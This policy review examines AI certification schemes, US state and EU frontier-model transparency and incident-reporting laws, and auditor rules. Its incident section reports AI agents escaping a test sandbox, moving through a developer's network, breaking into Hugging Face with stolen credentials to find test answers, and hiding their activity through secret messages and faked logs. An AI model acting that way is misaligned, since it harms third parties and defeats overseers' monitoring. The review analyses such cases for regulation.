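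AIUC-1 is a 2025 standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures agents. To be certified, a vendor must have its safeguards reviewed and its agent put through technical tests, which must be repeated every quarter. An insurer has a stronger reason than most certifiers to want strict tests, because it loses money when an agent it covers fails.

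*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate for a single use of a system, such as one hospital's use of a triage tool. Saparning argues that the ISO standards show whether a company followed the right procedures but not whether "this particular system" may run in a particular place. The proposed certificate would depend on five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A regulator would set a threshold for each score, and a system would have to meet all five. The certificate would include a digital fingerprint of the evidence, and the authorities could revoke the certificate after an accident or a change in the model.

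This would answer the question about version and place better than any certificate now in use. But the scoring needs more work. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet approves a system only if its scores are high enough. Taken literally, this rule would approve only the more dangerous systems, so the scale presumably has to be reversed. Nobody has yet shown how to reliably score something like a system's effects on society.

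### Whether to trust a certificate

A city choosing between 20 suppliers can't audit them all. If a supplier has a certificate, the city knows that an outsider has found an AI policy, people responsible for it and a procedure for correcting faults, which is useful to know about a small supplier with no reputation. The city can also compare the scopes of the certificates, but not performance, because the certificates don't cover it.

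Certification can improve the products too. Autischer and colleagues would probably not have compared accuracy by age if the catalogue hadn't included questions about fairness. It is harder to know whether ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar effect, because the auditors' findings are private. AWS announced that its surveillance audit in November 2025 produced "no findings". Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had an audit in 2026 with no failures and no suggested improvements. Such results may mean that the companies manage AI very well or that the auditors weren't very thorough.

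A common objection is that AI changes faster than certificates do. Automation Anywhere gets some of its models through outside services, and a supplier could replace one of them the week after an audit. Certified companies have to report major changes to their management system, but a new model may not count as one. The AI Act is stricter because a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, though the provider is normally the first to judge whether a change is substantial. AIUC-1's quarterly tests reduce the problem but require more work from the vendor.

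Critics also point out that the applicant pays the certifier. Under the rules in NABCB's checklist, a certifier may not advise its clients on AI or do their internal audits, and someone who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before auditing it. But the company still chooses its certifier and can move to another, so a strict certifier risks losing business. The amended AI Act handles this better for some systems that need an outside check and whose provider also built the general-purpose model inside them. The provider still pays, but it applies to the Commission, which assigns a notified body, so the provider can't choose its examiner.

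The most common mistake is probably reading a management certificate as a product test. Anthropic (2025) called its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "independent validation" of its framework for managing risk, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's elements. Both statements can be true even if the certifier didn't test Claude, the company's model, but a hurried customer may not notice the difference. The headline about Microsoft called the audit a "trust test" for Copilot, although the article itself explains that the certificate covers the management system.

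The certification rules forbid companies to put the certification mark on a product or imply that the product is certified, but people may still read a headline about the certificate that way. A large buyer can ask the vendor to share its statement of applicability and latest audit report in confidence, and can ask for separate test results on the version it would install. A job applicant or benefit claimant has no contract to negotiate and usually sees only the certificate.

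## What frontier developers must publish and what they do publish

Anthropic's management certificate contains no test results for Claude, but the company publishes some in a system card, the technical report a developer issues with a model. For years such reports were voluntary, and each company decided their contents. Three US states and the EU now require the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, to publish certain facts and report serious incidents to officials.

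### Three states, one template

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state.

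AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations of computation, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

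Most of the duties apply only to large developers, a category that depends on revenue. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but sells almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, however capable its models are.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. These are the main differences on publication and reporting:

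| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Statement that large developers file with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
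| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois alone also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, from 2028.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

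The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company sets its own thresholds for danger. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. General statements of principle may therefore be less likely to satisfy the New York law.

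A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the non-profit Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain limits.

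A legal duty probably gets more companies to publish something than a voluntary promise does. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one.

**The transparency report.** Before or when it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer has to publish:

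- its website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer also publishes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies.

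A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana recommended something similar for public registers, where empty fields usually go unexplained. But the duty to explain applies only to redactions, so a company that leaves an awkward result out of a summary doesn't have to tell readers that anything is missing.

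New York will also have a small registry. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026) requires large developers to file a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement doesn't have to identify any models. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

### What a minimal system card would contain

Many system cards contain more than the law requires, but a company can remove the voluntary parts at any time. To see what would remain, suppose a large developer in California releases a model and publishes only what SB 53 requires.

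| Question | What the card has to give | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | The release date, and a new report after any substantial modification | Smaller updates, and the products and organisations that use the model |
| 2. Purpose and people | Intended uses, general restrictions and languages | What people really use the model for, and how many they are |
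| 3. Data | Nothing | Where the training data came from and what the developer removed |
| 4. Performance | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The tests themselves, accuracy at ordinary tasks and results by group |
| 5. Failures | Nothing | Incidents, complaints and corrections |
| 6. Outside checks | The extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a way to contact the company | The evaluators' names, access and findings |

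Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required companies to disclose more about their training data, according to CalMatters (2025).

The fourth answer would help someone worried about biological weapons but would be nearly useless to most buyers. A hospital that wants a model for patient letters couldn't tell from the card whether the developer had tested for wrong doses. The hospital can at least test a publicly available model with its own letters, whereas a job applicant can't test an employer's hiring tool.

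The law also gives developers some say in which modifications count as substantial, since each developer explains in its own framework how it decides this. A developer that set a high threshold could change its model's behaviour several times a year without publishing a new card.

### Three audiences in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give different information to the public, to companies that build on the models, and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test.

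In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice on how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that it would not sign, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

| Audience | What it gets |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used to train the model, written on the AI Office's template. For systemic-risk models, signatories also publish summaries of their safety framework and model report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. |
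| Companies that build on the model | What the model can and can't do, how to connect it to other software, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data |
| The AI Office | Technical documentation on request, including the training process, computing power and energy use. For systemic-risk models, signatories also send their safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. |

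In the EU, developers must publish information about their training data, but they must publish a summary of their risk tests only under certain conditions. California's SB 53 always requires the risk test summary and doesn't cover training data. For a model sold in both places, the two sets of documents together therefore give a fuller picture than either alone.

The middle row of the table matters most for the systems in earlier cases. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model has a right to information it needs to write its own documentation. A job applicant who is assessed by the tool has no such right and depends on what the company passes on.

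The code goes further than SB 53 on outside evaluation. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties and how far they were involved, while the code's signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each systemic-risk model, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception is understandable while there are few such evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help more of them get started. The code also doesn't specify what counts as "appropriate" access for these evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues pointed out.

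Under the code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on how serious it is, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure how well its models could hack, and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access.

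The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and got in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

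Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena examined whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report it. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, all three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, although only California's was in force. It has four categories:

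| Category | Did the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt. |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm | No. The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but nobody was hurt. |
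| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Possibly, but only if three conditions were met |

The first of these conditions is deception aimed at the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when a report by outside investigators described how the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The faked logs are hard to explain as just a way of solving the task.

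The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach probably met this second condition as well, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Goyal and colleagues also describe the law as limited to behaviour outside an evaluation. Both descriptions are broader than the law's wording, which excludes only deception that the evaluation was meant to bring out.

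The third condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the most difficult to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it was met, because nobody was injured, the financial harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk a little. A lawyer for the other side could answer that the agents had just engaged in two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But she would still have to show that a disaster on the scale of $1 billion had become materially more likely, and the statute provides no way to measure that.

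California officials decided that no report was required. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the investigators had published their findings from the logs. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack, so the official view may change.

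Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company has to determine whether a model deceived anyone, and whether the risk has grown, before it owes the state a report. Investigators can often establish these things only after they have the details.

A mandatory report would also have been very short, since it has to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public couldn't have read it, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and the legislature an annual summary of anonymised and combined information, though there will be little to combine in a year with one or two incidents. Outsiders learned much more from the accounts OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish than they would have from a report filed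 under SB 53.

SB 53 also did not require a published report on every model involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI's website had no system card for it.

### Should the definition be wider?

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that would change what governments know about the risks, whether or not anyone has been hurt. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. The theft of a model's weights would always count. Under the present definition, such a theft alone is not a critical safety incident, even if a foreign government copies the weights of the most powerful model in the world.

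They also want officials to have the power to investigate, since the important questions are often specific to the case. In this one, people wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the agents' instructions were, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

A small state office that received hundreds of reports about minor faults might overlook an important one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena would deal with the volume of reports by giving companies longer to report less urgent events and letting them begin with a simple notice.

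A wider duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that tests its models less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena propose to address this by setting minimum requirements for the tests and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That seems right, although anonymous reports would do little to help a buyer compare developers.

The EU's code comes closer to what they propose because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would fit that category more easily than it would fit any part of the Californian definition. The report would still go to the AI Office, not the public.

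The breach has changed the politics of AI regulation in California. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

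### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a review from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may act too late. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

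The review was published in November 2026, a little over a year after Newsom signed the law. Singer and colleagues write that hypothetical risks became documented ones in that time, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into other organisations' databases without permission. The review calls the law a critical first step but finds that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It leaves some basic choices to the state, such as how much detail a safety framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. Since finishing the work, one of the writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, which gives all three inside knowledge but also a stake in how people judge the law.

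Much of the year's best-known evidence came from outside SB 53's reporting system. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible state assembly committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

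The published documents have been more useful. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was partly about a statement in the safety report released with the model, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Whether or not the accusation is right, the group could make it specific only because it could read what OpenAI had published.

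### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers publish about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and what happens after release. For example, one indicator might cover the computing power used in training, and another the company's acceptable use policy. For each indicator, the researchers give the company one point if it has disclosed enough to meet a set standard, and zero otherwise.

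| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 |

The rise and fall in scores partly reflect changes in method and in the companies covered. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and many disclosed information they had never published before. For the third, they revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 18-point drop reflects different questions and companies as well as less openness.

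The range of scores within one edition is easier to interpret. In December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and still operate commercially. A rival could fairly object that IBM's models are not among the most capable, so its secrets are worth less to competitors.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models and with what effects. The lack of computing figures makes the state laws harder to check, because they cover a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish the number. An outsider who finds no transparency report for a model may be unable to tell whether the company broke the law or was never subject to it. California's Department of Technology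 must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Scores for models also don't cover the products built on them. The AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 agents available at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

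Many agents run on another company's model. That model may well have a long system card, but the card is a poor substitute for testing the agent, which can act as well as answer questions. An agent with access to a company's computers can delete the wrong file, not just recommend deleting it.

Developers also disclose little about social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how 186 reports that developers had issued with their models covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label data. The reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics and non-profit groups covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used or what it paid its data workers.

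Developers told the researchers in interviews that they tend to give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators ask for them. If so, the state laws won't help much, because the only risk assessments they require companies to summarise are those about catastrophes.

### Counting statements without checking them

The usual objection to these indexes is that they reward companies for publishing statements, whether or not the statements are true. Suppose two companies each used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model. One publishes that figure, and the other publishes 5 × 10^25, which would put its model below the threshold in the state laws. Both would get the point for disclosing their computing power, and a third company that published nothing would score lower than the one that lied.

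Defenders of the indexes can reply that the indexes measure disclosure and were never presented as measures of honesty. A false figure is also easier to challenge than a missing one. A former employee may know the right number, or a researcher may notice that the published one doesn't match the number of chips the company used. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began similarly, when outsiders held a company to its own documents.

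The state laws make some false statements by developers punishable. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it follows its safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

SB 53's rule on false statements covers only part of what the indexes count. A company that misdescribed its data workers' pay or its model's results for different groups could gain points without breaking the rule. Where the rule does apply, someone still has to discover that the statement is false, and for most claims about internal tests, this requires access to the company's records, staff or model.

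## Laws that require or register outside auditors

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to let an outside auditor see some of those records every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In September, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. A bill in Congress would go further than either state.

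### A test of compliance

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with one section of the act. That section covers the safety framework, the report on each new model, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it. The audit required by the statute is therefore narrower than the one Levi and colleagues describe, which covers the act's obligations in general.

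If the law had applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an auditor could have checked whether the company followed its own incident response procedure, which every framework must describe. The auditor would not have had to decide whether OpenAI was required to file a report with the state.

The audit also checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that helps untrained people through at least 10 of 20 steps towards making a biological weapon. Its newest model gets them through nine, a committee reviews the result as the framework requires, and the company releases the model. The auditor finds the test records and the minutes, and concludes that the developer complied. A more cautious rival sets its limit at five steps but releases a model that gets people through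 six. The rival fails the audit, although its model is less dangerous on this measure.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, and an auditor's report would be good evidence against it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. For example, a vague promise to "test models thoroughly" is harder to break than a limit of five steps.

A compliance audit would provide evidence that outsiders can't get now. The watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law over GPT-5.3-Codex had to rely on documents the company had published. An auditor in Illinois could read the internal test records behind such documents and check whether the company had done what it said.

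### Choosing the auditor and limiting her access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers owning shares, but it may not cover selling consulting services to the developer. The act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer afterwards.

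No official has to approve the auditor. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. This is part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. The act refers to "materials" and doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to question staff or test the model. An auditor could argue that the model's weights are materials too, but would struggle to show that they are reasonably necessary for checking, for example, whether a committee met.

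To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, the developer may:

- make the auditor read documents on its premises;
- restrict note-taking;
- forbid her to copy, keep or remove anything;
- bind her to confidentiality.

These measures make leaks less likely, but they can weaken the audit. If the company later disputes a figure, an auditor who read 400 pages of test results without taking notes has to ask to see the page again before she can easily defend it. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start writing such restrictions into auditors' contracts well in advance, so an auditor may have to accept them before she knows what evidence she will need.

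### What the public report will contain

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "substantially complied" and, if there were material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report, signed by the lead auditor, lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

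Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy on its website and explains any redactions.

| Question | What the report has to give | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | Nothing about particular models | The models and versions whose records the auditor checked, and who uses them |
| 2. Purpose and people | Nothing | What people use the models for, and whom that affects |
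| 3. Data | Nothing | What the developer trained the models on |
| 4. Performance | Whether the developer substantially complied, and how good its internal controls are | Any test result for a model |
| 5. Failures | Material deviations from the section, the reasons for them and recommended improvements, unless redacted | Smaller deviations, incidents involving the models, and whether the company fixed anything |
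| 6. Outside checks | The auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest, and the kinds of information they reviewed | The evidence itself, and any way to repeat the audit |

The fifth and sixth answers are better than those from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because a certified company can keep its auditors' findings private. But a hospital choosing a model for patient letters would learn only that the developer keeps its promises about catastrophic risk.

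State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. Another section of the act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

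The first reports may be slow to appear. The duty to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that day would have little to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### California's verification organisations

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and when they lose the designation.

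An applicant has to describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical experts and is not controlled by the company it would assess. A designated organisation may charge the company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

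Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. Each sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. The report doesn't have to include what the organisation found at any company, so an outside assessor reading it might not learn whether any AI system passed.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft that would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for meeting the law and one for safety well beyond what it requires. The final law has no commission and leaves the agency to identify existing standards and practices.

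### The legal protection that California dropped

The biggest change concerned lawsuits. An early draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

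One argument for this idea is that developers may not join a voluntary scheme without some benefit in return, since certification costs money and exposes faults. Lawsuits can only punish careless companies after an accident, so legal protection would add a reward for careful ones beforehand. Private certifiers could also probably update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The argument against it is that the certifier's judgement would count in court against people who had no part in choosing the certifier. Suppose a certified chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine and a patient is harmed. To overcome the presumption, her lawyer would need evidence of carelessness, most of which is in the developer's files. The certificate might also have little to do with her injury. The draft required certifiers to plan for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons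 and malign persuasion, so a product could have passed demanding tests for all of these without anyone checking its advice on doses.

Developers would also have had a reason to look for the easiest certifier. The draft partly guarded against this by directing the attorney general to set minimum requirements and requiring certifiers to withdraw certificates from products that no longer met their rules.

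It is unclear how much difference the presumption would have made, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. In practice, it might have affected settlements, since a patient with a weak case against a certified opponent would be more likely to give up.

Under the final law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the state-identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a patient sues over medical advice, for example, the developer can tell the court that it paid for an audit, and the patient's lawyer can point out that the auditor never looked at medical advice. This compromise gives companies less reason to join the scheme.

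### A registry of auditors

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, not AI systems. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary test of how well a chatbot answers medical questions would probably not be covered.

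The registry will show each auditor's name, contact details, certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of up to 500 words. It will also include the auditor's standard procedure and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, although the auditor may redact trade secrets. Auditors don't need to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience to register. The state must display a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Readers will need this notice because they could easily mistake a registration number on an advertisement for an endorsement.

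The law is stricter about how auditors behave once they have registered:

- They can't audit a company if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They can't audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for what they are auditing.
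- Nobody may look for a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

An earlier draft of the last rule would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the company they had audited. Under the final law, an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company days later. Licensed accountants are exempt from the whole list if they follow their own profession's rules.

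Each audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. Casper and colleagues argued for a similar requirement, that every report state what access the auditor had. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. The law doesn't require the state to publish the complaints, so a company choosing an auditor might not find out that earlier clients had complained.

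For now, the registry is mostly preparation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes its purpose as identifying reliable auditors in case a future law requires audits, and MLex (2026) expects more rules to follow. The state estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the cost of running the scheme, but if 50 auditors split even the lower estimate, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a non-profit group.

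### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require two different examinations. One is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The other, for the biggest companies, asks whether the developer's safety measures are good enough. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the Illinois law as follows:

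| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the outsider decides | Whether the developer complied with one section of the act | Whether it followed its own framework | Whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |
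| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who approves the outsider | Nobody | Nobody | The Commerce Department, through a licence |

The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't remove anything before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access.

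In the example of the 20 steps, a verifier could object that nine steps are already too many. To decide whether they are, it would use the bill's definition of acceptable risk, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill has no formula, but the simplest way to apply the definition is to multiply probability by size. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, which is less than the expected benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model fails.

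Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that has never happened, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk.

The bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the first, Energy and Commerce. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

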